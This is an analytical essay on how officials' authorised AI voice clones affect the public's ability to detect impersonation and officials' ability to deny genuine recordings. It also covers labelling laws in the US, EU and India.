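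Most recipients need to know how common clones are among genuine messages of the kind they have just received, rather than among all messages. Authorised clones can be very rare in a country and still make up all of an official's messages in one language. Every genuine call in which Adams spoke Yiddish was a clone, because he doesn't speak the language. A Yiddish speaker who noticed that the voice was synthetic therefore learned nothing about whether the mayor's office had made the call, while an English speaker who noticed the same thing in a video of a mayoral speech had good reason to be suspicious.

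### How much is a "fake" verdict worth?

Some simple arithmetic shows how fast the warning loses value. Suppose that 10% of the messages in an official's voice are forgeries, and that every forgery is a clone. Let s be the share of genuine messages that are clones too. A listener, or a piece of detection software, now judges that a message sounds fake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the message is a forgery:

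P(forged | sounds fake) = 0.1H / [0.1H + 0.9 × (sH + (1 − s)F)]

H is again the share of synthetic clips that the judge calls fake, and F is the share of real recordings that the judge calls fake. Listeners in the 2026 game by Müller and Choong had an H of 71.2% and an F of 35.9%. Software that is right 94.5% of the time on both kinds of clip has an H of 94.5% and an F of 5.5%.

If 100 of 1,000 messages are forgeries and officials never use clones, listeners flag 71 of the forgeries and 323 of the 900 real recordings, so a flagged message has an 18% chance of being a forgery. If half of the genuine messages are authorised clones, listeners flag the same 71 forgeries, 320 authorised clones and 162 real recordings, and the chance falls to 13%. When officials never use clones, detection software flags about 94 forgeries and only 50 real recordings, so a message it flags has a 66% chance of being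 a forgery. When half of the genuine messages are clones, the software also flags 425 authorised clones, and the chance drops to 17%.

| Share of genuine messages that are clones | Listeners say "fake" | Software that is right 94.5% of the time says "fake" | Perfect software says "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 66% | 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| 10% | 17% | 42% | 53% |
| 50% | 13% | 17% | 18% |
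| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Without judging a message, a citizen should put the chance that it is forged at 10%. If a careful listener judges it fake, that chance rises by at most eight points, so official use can remove at most eight points. If the software flags it, the chance rises by 56 points, but 24 of those are lost when one genuine message in ten is an authorised clone. Official use therefore weakens good detectors much more than it weakens human listening.

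Better software does not solve the problem. Once half of the genuine messages are clones, a perfect detector of synthetic speech does hardly better than the imperfect one at spotting impersonation, and once all of them are, no detector does better than guessing. Listeners and software can detect signs that audio is synthetic, but not whether the official authorised it, and each authorised clone makes synthetic audio a weaker sign of impersonation.

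Official use of clones weakens the software's "real" verdicts less than its "fake" ones. If officials never use clones, about 0.6% of the messages that pass the software are forgeries. If half of the genuine messages are cloned, the figure is still only 1.2%. A broadcaster could still use the software to clear genuine recordings, but it could no longer use the software alone to reject a message as a forgery, and half of the official's real messages would fail the test.

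The example depends on several assumptions. The 10% share of forgeries is invented. If only 1% of messages were forgeries, the software's figure would start at 15% and fall to 6% when one genuine message in ten was a clone. The example also assumes that sanctioned and forged clones sound equally synthetic, though a press office might make a better clone than a hurried impostor. It leaves out forgeries made by editing recordings or by human mimics. The listeners' figures come from people who were looking for fakes, and the software's figure would probably be lower for a cloning system that was not in its training data. Nobody in the example knows where a message came from or sees a label. F stays fixed as clones spread. If it rose, as Lavan and colleagues' results suggest it might, the listeners' figures would fall somewhat faster.

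### Impostors who needed no precedent

Forged voices deceived people long before officials published any clones. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which criminals reportedly imitated the voice of a German energy executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer about $240,000. Voters in New Hampshire had no known official clone of Biden to get used to, and someone was leaving voicemails in Rubio's voice seven months before the Fannie Mae advertisement first appeared. Listeners in these cases failed to consider cloning, or considered it too late, so they had little suspicion for an official precedent to weaken.

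The objection is a good one against the claim that sanctioned clones created the problem, but it does not show that they leave the problem unchanged. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how many people the same forged call deceives in a city whose mayor uses a clone and in one whose mayor doesn't, and no such comparison exists.

Sanctioned clones could also help impostors even when listeners notice that a voice sounds artificial. Suppose a caller claiming to be a minister sounds slightly robotic, and the listener says so. Until recently the impostor had no good answer. If everyone knows that the minister uses an AI voice, the impostor can admit to using one and say that the minister approved it, perhaps borrowing the phrase "used with permission" from an advertisement. Suspicious people, who were otherwise the hardest to fool, are the most open to this answer.

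### What else can a citizen check?

Citizens can check who is calling without relying on how the voice sounds. They can ring back on a number they found independently, and the FBI also suggests agreeing on a secret word with family members. Official clones don't weaken either check.

People don't always check safely, though. *Falling for Phishing* (2021) observed how people respond to suspicious emails and found that many prefer to check a message before deciding whether it is genuine. It notes that earlier experiments missed this because they made participants give a verdict straight away. Some people checked by ringing the phone number in the email or clicking its link to see where it led. Someone who rings the number given in a fake voicemail from a governor will reach the impostor or an accomplice.

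Some people have fewer checks to choose from. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how people prove their identity to government services, blind and low-vision participants described visual identity checks as inaccessible, which leaves them relying mainly on voice. One who had heard AI imitations said that "you can't really tell the difference". Another participant's family had agreed on code words, without help from any institution, after scammers made fake emergency calls to older people she knew.

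Families can agree on a secret word to verify a caller, but a president cannot share one with the whole electorate. People may ring back to check a request for money, but few will ring the city to confirm that a job fair is real. The premise should therefore be only that many citizens don't know a safe way to check a message, and that most won't bother when the message is ordinary, even though checks exist. The synthetic sound of a cloned voice was the only warning that took them no effort.

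### Could disclosed clones teach people to be careful?

A rival hypothesis is that official use makes the public harder to fool. A mayor who says openly "this is an AI copy of my voice" shows listeners that software can copy a voice, and that a familiar voice doesn't prove who is speaking. People who learn this should then stop trusting a voice because they recognise it and look for better evidence.

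Many people could benefit from learning, through an official's authorised clone, that voices can be faked. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, cites a Kaspersky survey in which 66% of Brazilians did not know what a deepfake was. He argues that organisations should trust no voice or face until someone has confirmed the message through a separate channel. He borrows this policy from network security, where systems verify every user and device, including those already inside the network. His argument is not evidence that people would behave this way. Xavier also cites a McAfee survey in which 70% of people doubted that they could tell a cloned voice from a real one, and people who already have that doubt would gain little from hearing an official's clone.

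If official use makes people less wary of cloned voices, those who have heard authorised clones will accept more forgeries than those who haven't. If it teaches them to be more careful, they will accept fewer, or ring back more often before they act. Counting rejected forgeries is not enough to show that people have learned, because people who had become suspicious of every message would also reject more forgeries. People who had learned to be careful would check more often without rejecting more genuine messages.

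Both effects could occur at once. Someone might stop treating a synthetic sound as a sign of fraud and stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. That person is safer if they know another way to check who is speaking, but otherwise has lost both clues.

The public could not have learned much from most of the known cases. Adams's calls had no disclosure, and the disclosure on the Fannie Mae advertisement was easy to miss. People could have learned more from Representative Wexton's speech and Khan's captioned rally, but those audiences already knew why the speaker needed a clone. They may have learned that a clone can speak for someone who can't, which is a much narrower lesson than to distrust the next phone call.

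*Digital Lyrebirds* reports experiments in which people playing an investment game trusted an automated voice agent significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. A person's own voice is a very unusual case, and an official's may not have the same effect. But if people trust a machine more because its voice is familiar, knowing that voices can be copied may not be enough to stop them responding to a clone.

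### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have let people hear authorised clones and then tested whether they could spot an impostor. Researchers could play one group several official messages in a disclosed clone, another group the same messages in an undisclosed clone, and a third group ordinary recordings. Some days later, they would send everyone a message, either forged or genuine, without mentioning fakes, and record who believed it and who checked.

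The experiment would need a lot of people, because each person is unprepared only for the first message. If exposure cut the share of forgeries that people caught from 61% to 56%, researchers would need to send forgeries to about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The existing evidence comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants ran a study using something very like an authorised clone. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the researchers made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate from the same script, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. Viewers who saw the disclaimer became more mistrustful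 even if the advertisement contained no AI, as one would expect if people react more to being told about AI than to how the voice sounds. The consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers. The study also measured opinions of one advertisement, so it cannot show whether those viewers would later have believed an impostor.

Erscoi and Kinnunen tested whether the setting in which people hear a voice affects how well they detect synthetic speech. They told some participants that they were evaluating a groundbreaking technology and others that a malicious group was targeting their platform. Participants saw a pleasant or an unpleasant picture before each clip, depending on their group. On a random half of the trials, the clip was labelled "This originates from a verified source", whether or not it was synthetic. None of these cues by itself reliably affected detection.

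The label matters most here, since using an official channel implies much the same thing. If official backing made people worse at noticing synthetic speech, they should have marked less of it when they saw the label. They marked about three percentage points less, which could easily be chance. But with so few participants, the data are compatible with anything from a gain of one point to a loss of seven. A seven-point loss would be serious, since listeners marked only 19.4% of synthetic speech overall. They also spent about half a minute less on the clips with the label. The instructions had told everyone to look for artificial speech, which probably reduced the effect of any reassurance.

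The largest of the indirect studies, *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026), concerns trust in video calls. It showed 2,000 Americans short videos of people telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some speakers appeared as filmed, some with smoothed skin and a virtual background, and some as animated avatars. Each participant saw only one type of video in one experiment and a mixture in the other. The mixture is closer to a world where some official messages use clones and others don't.

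On a scale from 0 to 1, avatars scored 0.485 for trustworthiness against 0.51 for unaltered speakers when participants saw only one type of video. When participants saw a mixture of types, the scores were 0.419 and 0.499, a gap about three times as wide. Those who saw the mixture were also less confident in judging the altered videos. Yet participants believed avatars about as often as they believed other speakers, and were no better or worse at detecting lies. Their accuracy was only slightly better than chance in every condition.

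Reassuringly, trust in the unaltered speakers did not fall significantly when avatars appeared alongside them. Lavan and colleagues found the opposite with voices, as listeners doubted more human recordings after hearing clones among them. This is possibly because participants could tell which speakers were avatars (those who saw the mixture counted 2.2 on average, and there were two), while clones are hard to pick out. People may distrust only the AI they can recognise, but become more suspicious of everything when they can't recognise it. If so, undisclosed clones would do more damage than disclosed ones. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, and the avatars altered faces, whereas the impersonation threat concerns voices.

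### Banks and tax collectors

Organisations were sending genuine messages that looked like forgeries long before officials began cloning their voices. The comparison isn't exact, but people received these messages in real life, and one careful experiment used the actual messages.

Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, asked 1,000 people in Kenya to judge 12 text messages: eight real scams and four genuine messages from banks or phone companies. After the first six, half of the participants received the usual warnings about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs. The warnings led people to catch more scams but also to reject more genuine messages. They became more confident but no better at telling the two apart. Paying participants for correct answers made no difference.

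In the Kenyan experiment, some of the genuine messages contained a feature that the tips warned about. Participants were more likely to mistake these for scams, although Kubilay and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. A message from a sanctioned clone is also genuine but has a feature that the public has learned to fear. The result therefore suggests that the immediate harm of sanctioned clones is that people ignore messages they should believe. The experiment did not test whether people who receive many such messages fall for more scams, which is the question that matters for impersonation.

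The tips did help better-educated participants and those with more experience of digital finance. This counts against the teaching hypothesis, since a lesson that helps only people who already know a good deal would miss those who need it most.

Evidence on text-message fraud also suggests that people become suspicious of genuine messages as well as fake ones. *Mitigating Smishing* (2024), a review, cites a study by Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum in which 76.5% of participants wrongly judged simulated genuine texts to be fake. Many phone users may now assume that any unexpected text is a scam.

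In *When Bank Communication is Indistinguishable from Phishing Attacks* (2019), the security writer Troy Hunt describes a call from a concealed number. The caller claimed to be from his bank, St George, and asked for his date of birth. Hunt offered to ring back on the number from the bank's website, but the caller told him not to use it and offered another one, so he hung up. After a third call, he rang the bank to report a scam and learned that the calls were genuine and his account had been overdrawn for days. Another bank, NAB, had sent him advice on spotting suspicious messages and then sent customers a genuine email that went against that advice.

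Hunt lost several days and the bank could no longer reach a cautious customer, but no impostor took his money. His case supports the idea that bad official practice makes genuine messages harder to recognise. It involved no forgery, so it cannot show that forgeries also became harder to recognise. American Express handled the same problem better. When Hunt refused to identify himself to its caller, the caller told him to ring the number on the back of his card.

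Impostors can also create the resemblance by copying genuine messages. Nawrocki (2025), in *Why Fraud in Bank Communications Has Been So Hard to Shake*, describes research by the consultancy Javelin which found that scammers have begun to copy what bank staff do, so that banks' real messages look more and more like scams. Voice impostors will likewise copy an official's real manner whether or not the official uses a clone. Avoiding clones would therefore preserve one difference between genuine and forged messages, but not all of them.

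The closest parallel to an official's authorised voice clone is a change in American tax collection. For years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told taxpayers that it always wrote before phoning, so they could easily recognise a scam call. Then a law signed in late 2015 required the agency to hand some overdue debts to private collectors, who would phone people. Zaretsky, in *The Case of Tax Scams, Private Debt Collectors, and Wishful Thinking*, predicted that scammers would soon claim to be "a collection agency hired by the IRS". The Identity Theft Resource Center's *IRS Asks Taxpayers To Watch Out for Scam Calls* warned that the programme could "undo" years of advice. Neither forecast showed that more people lost money.

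A sanctioned clone would give an impostor the same excuse. The old rule that all such calls were fake worked because it had no exceptions a caller could claim. Once the government authorised some calls, a taxpayer had to work out whether each call was one of them, which is much harder. "The mayor never uses an AI voice" would be an equally simple rule, but a single sanctioned clone would end it.

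The US tax agency, the IRS, gives taxpayers a way to check a debt collector's call without judging the caller's voice. Its *Private debt collection*, which acknowledges that continual impersonation calls could cause confusion, says the agency writes to the taxpayer when it transfers a debt, and the collector then sends a second letter. *IRS using private debt collectors*, from the US consumer protection bureau, the CFPB, explains that both letters carry an authentication number unique to that taxpayer, and that a real collector never takes payment directly but tells people to pay the Treasury. Zaretsky had already noted a weakness in relying on letters, which is that some people never open them.

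## Can officials now deny genuine recordings?

People who are warned about forged voices learn that a convincing recording may be fake. This also helps an official deny something he really said by calling the recording a clone. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, since the excuse works only on people who know that software can imitate a person.

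They also described a riskier version, in which the accused person fabricates audio or video that seems to contradict the accusation. A plain false denial requires no software, only that listeners know somebody could have cloned the official's voice.

### Doubt and loyalty

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two ways a false denial can help a politician. One is to create doubt about the evidence. When images of police violence in Catalonia circulated in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. He didn't have to show that any particular picture was fake, because people who no longer know what to believe have less reason to blame the government.

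A politician can also rally supporters against whoever released the evidence. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of himself insulting women and Black people "phony" and accused his opponents of using such tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts confirmed that the tapes were real. Fouts denied them in 2017, before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

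According to the Press Herald, Donald Trump similarly said that the Lincoln Project, a group of Republicans who oppose him, was using AI in its commercials to make him look bad. The advertisement showed incidents from his presidency that many independent observers had witnessed.

### Experiments on false denials

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments about half watched a video. Some then saw no reply from the politician. Others saw a reply that the researchers had written in the politician's name, which called the story false or the video a deepfake. All rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for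 and donate to the politician.

The false denials worked against written accounts, raising support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across four experiments when they appealed to doubt and 0.21 when they appealed to loyalty. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed the politician if he did not reply, compared with 32% to 34% after a false denial. Members of the other party also became slightly more favourable.

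Video was much harder to deny. Three of the four tests found no reliable gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when the appeal to loyalty raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling was running high, or that more people had heard of deepfakes by then. The share of respondents who had never heard of them was 22% in early 2021 and 8% in late 2022, though the two samples came from different survey platforms. If awareness was the reason, denying a real video probably works better today than it did in 2021.

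One experiment casts doubt on how much of this benefit comes from AI. Claiming misinformation earned politicians 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a simple denial that did not mention misinformation, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians who say "I never said that" may do nearly as well as those who say "that is fake", as they presumably did before deepfakes. But Schiff and colleagues note that simple denials may also have become more effective because people now trust information less.

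The evidence on whether participants believed the denials is mixed. The last experiment asked most directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35% after a false denial. Earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, mostly found no change in belief, even where support for the politician rose. Some people may reward a politician for fighting back without believing the denial.

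### Disbelieving scandals on one's own side

Some people reject a genuine recording before anyone has denied it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants sorted eight news videos into real clips and deepfakes. They often mistook real videos for deepfakes when these showed a leading member of their own party in a scandal. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* gives figures from the study, which surveyed 5,724 Americans in late 2020. One real clip showed Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president about a post-election deal. Half of the Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20% of the Democrats did.

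Participants were also less likely to believe a genuine clip when it reflected well on the other party. When shown a real clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, 81% of Republicans believed it was real, compared with 58% of Democrats. Participants knew that some clips were fake, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at home. But both parties had the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the gap. If an official falsely claims that a genuine recording is fake, their own voters may be easy to persuade.

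Participants were also more likely to call a deepfake false when its content was sensational. They identified a fake of Trump announcing his resignation 89% of the time, but a fake of Hillary Clinton criticising an opponent's tax plan only 21% of the time. They had another reason to doubt the Trump fake, since he had not resigned. Still, if people treat outrageous content as a sign of fakery, officials will find it easiest to deny genuine recordings of their most outrageous remarks.

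None of these experiments shows how well a false denial works against audio alone, the most relevant format for voices. Barari and colleagues did include audio in an earlier part of their study, where an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren deceived 44% of participants as audio and 42% as video or as text. Schiff and colleagues found that denials worked against text but mostly failed against video, so formats that are equally believable at first can still differ in how well they withstand a denial. Leaked audio could fall anywhere between the two.

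### Two recordings from Sudan

In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, the Sudanese politician who blamed AI for a genuine recording, issued what he called a joint public statement with another man heard on the recording. He argued that the technology had advanced and that anyone could obtain samples of their voices. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post on X and judged that 91.4% distrusted the statement and 1.9% accepted it.

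About a third of the reasons Mohamed coded in the distrustful comments were arguments that AI had not made the recording. Commenters pointed to insider jokes, local slang and voices that overlapped in a way they thought AI could not yet produce. The argument about overlapping voices gets weaker as the software improves. Others demanded that Ardol stand by his words or cited his reputation. A few said he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking, so they might have believed a president who made the same excuse.

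In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted a forged recording in which General al-Burhan, the army chief, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Mohamed judged that 82.1% of 106 comments distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. But only 10.3% of the coded reasons for distrust concerned AI, while 37% concerned Gould or his motives. Another 16.4% came from people who thought the recording was genuine and objected only to Gould's description of it. One such commenter, who was counted as distrusting the post, argued that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned were close to military sites, so the army had better use them.

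So Ardol's false denial seems to have failed, but that is weak evidence of whether Sudanese listeners can tell real recordings from fake ones. The percentages are also a poor measure of belief, because nobody asked the commenters whether they trusted the recording, and people who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than those who only read them. Choosing the most-liked comments favours popular opinions, so some readers may have believed Ardol without saying so or without getting likes. Mohamed acknowledges most of these problems.

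Mbofana (2026) writes in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?* that prominent people in Zimbabwe almost always dismiss leaked recordings as voice clones. This is a columnist's impression, and some of the recordings may really be fakes.

Opponents can deny genuine recordings too. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that the RSF commander, Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, of 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing claims that he was dead. Of these, 47.4% distrusted the video or were unsure about it. According to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped to set off a failed coup.

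### What a sanctioned clone adds

Officials can also have trouble proving that a fake recording is fake. In December 2026 a 23-second clip appeared online in which a voice like that of Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass made harmful remarks about immigrants, according to MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). Bass said the clip was AI-generated. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reports that she also urged people to verify the source of information before sharing it. Nothing suggests that the clip is genuine, but people who tried to verify it would have had little evidence besides her word.

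When a real recording passes a good detector, voters who trust the detector have little reason to believe an official who blames AI for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability a voter should assign to a recording being fake after it has passed a detector. In the earlier example, where one message in ten was a forgery and officials never used clones, that probability was only about 0.6%. It would rise to about 6% if the software caught only half of the fakes.

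The calculation treats every synthetic recording as a fake, which is wrong for an official who uses an authorised clone. The rest of this argument is inferred from how clones work, not from any known case. A mayor who publishes messages in a clone of her own voice can respond to a damaging recording by saying that the clone produced it, or that her staff issued it without her approval.

The first excuse is fairly weak if she spoke the words herself. Software may well identify the audio as human, and a clone that reads scripts is unlikely to have produced a conversation over dinner. The excuse is still a little better than the one other mayors could give, because her office has a good copy of her voice that several people can use.

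The second excuse is much stronger. Suppose a mayor approved a cloned message that promised tenants a rent freeze, and now wants to disown the promise. Software will correctly identify the audio as synthetic, but it cannot determine whether she read the script. A mayor whose staff really had acted alone could not prove it either.

Opponents could also use the clone against her by claiming that she is ill or no longer in charge and that aides are speaking through the software, much as Trump suggested that Biden's aides had signed documents for him with an autopen.

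### Who answers for a clone's words?

Officials who read a speech aloud cannot claim never to have seen it, even if somebody else wrote it. With a voice clone, one person can write the words, a second approve them and a third run the software, so the official may not know what listeners heard in their voice.

The Fannie Mae advertisement shows how little the public may learn about this. Campaigns & Elections reports that Trump's administration gave permission for the clone, which leaves open whether he gave it himself. The phrase "used with permission" refers to his voice and does not show whether he saw the script. If the advertisement had made a false promise to home buyers, Trump could have blamed his aides, and they could have pointed to the permission.

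The simplest remedy would be a rule that officials are responsible for whatever their authorised clones say through official channels, since they choose to have a clone, benefit from it, and decide who can use it. Without such a rule, officials would have an incentive not to read the scripts, so that they could disown them later. One objection is that a disloyal aide could make the clone say things the official doesn't believe. It would be unfair to attribute those views to the official, but reasonable to expect a prompt correction and an explanation of how the aide got access.

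A record of approval would help to separate these cases. For each message, it would need to contain the final script, any translation, who approved it and when, and a fingerprint of the audio file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). It should also list everything the clone generated, including unpublished drafts, and who had access. The office would have to make the entry before publication and give a copy to an outside body, such as a public archive. Otherwise, it could write the record afterwards to suit its story.

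Work on war crimes evidence suggests how to use such a record. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers what the International Criminal Court should do when someone objects that a video or recording may be AI-generated. Objecting takes little effort, while authentication can require original files, laboratory work and expert witnesses. Dashti proposes that the side offering the evidence should first make a basic case that it is authentic, and that the objector should then give a specific reason for doubt, beyond the existence of AI, before the judges look more closely.

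Under Dashti's threshold, a mayor's claim that staff made a recording with the mayor's voice clone would deserve consideration only if the mayor could say who generated it and when. Dashti keeps the threshold low because defendants in a criminal trial do not have to prove anything. Voters can reasonably ask for more from a mayor, whose office holds the records.

A log of approved messages could also help officials deny genuine recordings. A secret recording would not be in the log, so a mayor caught on tape could point to its absence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly finds that unsigned recordings become easier to deny once most genuine ones carry a signature. Leaks, which the public often needs most, would be among the unsigned. Dashti argues that judges should not reject evidence from ordinary phones just because it lacks such credentials, and recordings missing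 from the log should be treated the same way. Although an entry is good evidence that the office issued a message, a missing entry is almost no evidence of what the mayor said in private.

A record of approval also works only if the words exist before the clone speaks them, so it can't cover conversational clones like the one Jadoun tried out on voters. A transcript would show what the clone had said, but only after the voter had heard it. An official who uses such a clone must either accept responsibility for promises he has never seen or tell callers that the answers don't commit him, in which case it's hard to see why the clone should use his voice.

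## Do disclosure rules and labels solve the problem?

Lawmakers who worry about synthetic voices have mostly chosen to require disclosure labels, which are spoken or written statements that a voice is AI-generated. The European Union, India and many American states now require labels of some kind. A label would have corrected the false impression that Adams's calls in Mandarin left. Impostors will ignore these rules, so labels can help against them only indirectly, by changing what people infer from messages without a label.

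### Who needs permission to call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main American law on robocalls, forbids most calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed in advance. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that a cloned voice is artificial, because no person is speaking the words. Nobody who commented on the question had opposed this reading, and a federal appeals court had already described artificial voices in similar terms.

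The ruling does little to tell listeners that a voice is cloned. The law treats a mayor's own recording and a clone of his voice alike, because it covers both prerecorded and artificial voices. Callers must state at the start who is responsible for the call, but they need not mention AI. A clone that opened with the name of the mayor's office would satisfy this rule and still leave listeners believing the mayor spoke Yiddish.

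The FCC argued that the consent requirement also puts people on their guard, since anyone who gets such a call without having agreed to it knows to be cautious. That works only if genuine official calls always require consent, and many don't. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2020) held that the consent rule binds "persons", and that federal and state governments on official business are not persons, because American courts presume that the word excludes a sovereign. A governor may therefore call every mobile phone in the state with a clone of her voice without consent. The rule does bind cities, counties and towns, which are not sovereign, so a mayor would need consent. It also binds contractors who call on a government's behalf, although they can ask a court for immunity.

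Calls for emergency purposes are exempt whoever makes them, which would cover an evacuation order but not an invitation to a hiring hall. Calls about an official's re-election are not exempt. Whether Adams's calls complied depends partly on whether the recipients had given the city their numbers for that kind of call. The 2020 order interpreted only the consent rule and left open whether federal and state governments must identify themselves at the start of a call.

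In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges need not accept the FCC's interpretation of this law. A judge could now disagree with either FCC ruling, but the appeals court's description suggests that the one on cloned voices is fairly safe.

Later in 2024 the FCC proposed a more significant rule, which would require callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of the call, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. People with disabilities who use AI to speak by phone would be exempt from the restrictions on artificial voices, which would protect someone in Wexton's position. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

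### Europe's duty to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a late amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the disclosure duties in place. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

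The Act separates providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and release it under their own name, from deployers, who use one under their own authority. Both groups include public authorities, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A deployer who publishes a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial, no later than the audience's first exposure to it. A ministry that builds its own cloning system is also a provider and must mark the audio so that software can detect that it is artificial. If a clone holds conversations, its provider must design it so that people learn they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

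A realistic authorised clone almost certainly counts as a deepfake and needs a label in Europe, though the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. The law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises the Commission's definition of a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content, including audio, that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Even if a minister approved every word of a cloned message, listeners would wrongly believe that the minister had spoken the words. Greenberg Traurig (2026), another law firm, notes that the deployer's intention to deceive is irrelevant under the Commission's draft guidelines. The final version kept most of the draft's approach and added digital replicas, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*.

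A minister's office would find it hard to pass the duty to somebody else. Under the guidelines, a company that merely orders an advertisement, and has no say in whether the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. But someone in the office must have agreed to let the agency copy the minister's voice.

The larger gap is that labels can be lost when content is copied. Platforms and broadcasters that merely pass content on are not deployers, and the Commission can only encourage them to keep the label. The deployer must take proportionate steps to see that the label reaches the intended audience, but has little control over strangers who crop it out. Trump's Fannie Mae advertisement lost its disclaimer when he posted it on his own social network. The Act can reach foreign deployers who put deepfakes on the open internet and foresee that Europeans will see them, so read literally it could cover an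 advertisement like that one. It would cover the person who shared the video only if he also had authority over the use of AI. European regulators are unlikely to bring such a case against an American president.

Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the EU AI Act's labelling rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A ministry has no turnover, and the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies. The Act also exempts deepfakes made with AI that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, so a police force with that authority could use an unlabelled clone. An impostor who clones voices for money has the same duty to label as a ministry, but is already willing to break fraud laws and so is unlikely to comply.

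### American states and India

By 2025 more than two dozen American states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most were written to stop campaigns from faking a rival's words, and they barely address politicians who clone themselves. Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake to influence an election only if the person depicted did not consent. Washington state requires a spoken notice at the beginning and end of an audio-only deepfake, and at least every two minutes in a longer one, but it gives the right to sue to the candidate whose speech was altered, who won't sue over a clone they ordered. Laws about election communications also wouldn't cover most government announcements, including nearly everything Adams's clone said.

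These laws also face challenges under the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes but left in place its requirement for a spoken notice on audio-only material. In 2025 he struck the law down.

India's rules go further. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, notes that amendments to the country's IT Rules in 2026 strengthened the requirements for labelling and tracing synthetic content. The amendments took effect in February and call for a disclosure at the start of synthetic audio. They were written mainly for online platforms, so it is unclear how well they fit the calls that contractors place to lists of voters, the most common use of clones in Indian campaigns. In October 2025, the Election Commission of India had told parties to label synthetic campaign material and,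 for audio, to put the label in the first 10% of the recording, which is the first three seconds of a 30-second call.

Seth also describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees in less than an hour to a caller who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. The case became public in August 2026, six months after the amended rules took effect.

### What a missing label is worth

Labels can help people spot impersonation even though fraudsters will not use them. If every official who uses a clone labels it, a voice that sounds synthetic and has no label is probably a forgery. People could then treat an unlabelled synthetic voice as a warning sign, as they could before officials began using clones.

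The earlier example shows how much of the detection software's usefulness labels could restore. In that example, 100 of 1,000 messages in an official's voice are forgeries, half of the 900 genuine ones are authorised clones, and the software is right 94.5% of the time. With labels, a broadcaster could treat a message as suspect only if the software calls it synthetic and it carries no label.

| What officials and impostors do | Forgeries flagged | Genuine messages flagged | Chance that a flagged message is forged |
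|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses labels | 94 | 450 | 17% |
| Officials label every clone, impostors label none | 94 | 25 | 79% |
| Officials forget one clone in ten, impostors label none | 94 | 67 | 58% |
| Officials forget one in ten, half of the forgeries carry a copied label | 47 | 67 | 41% |
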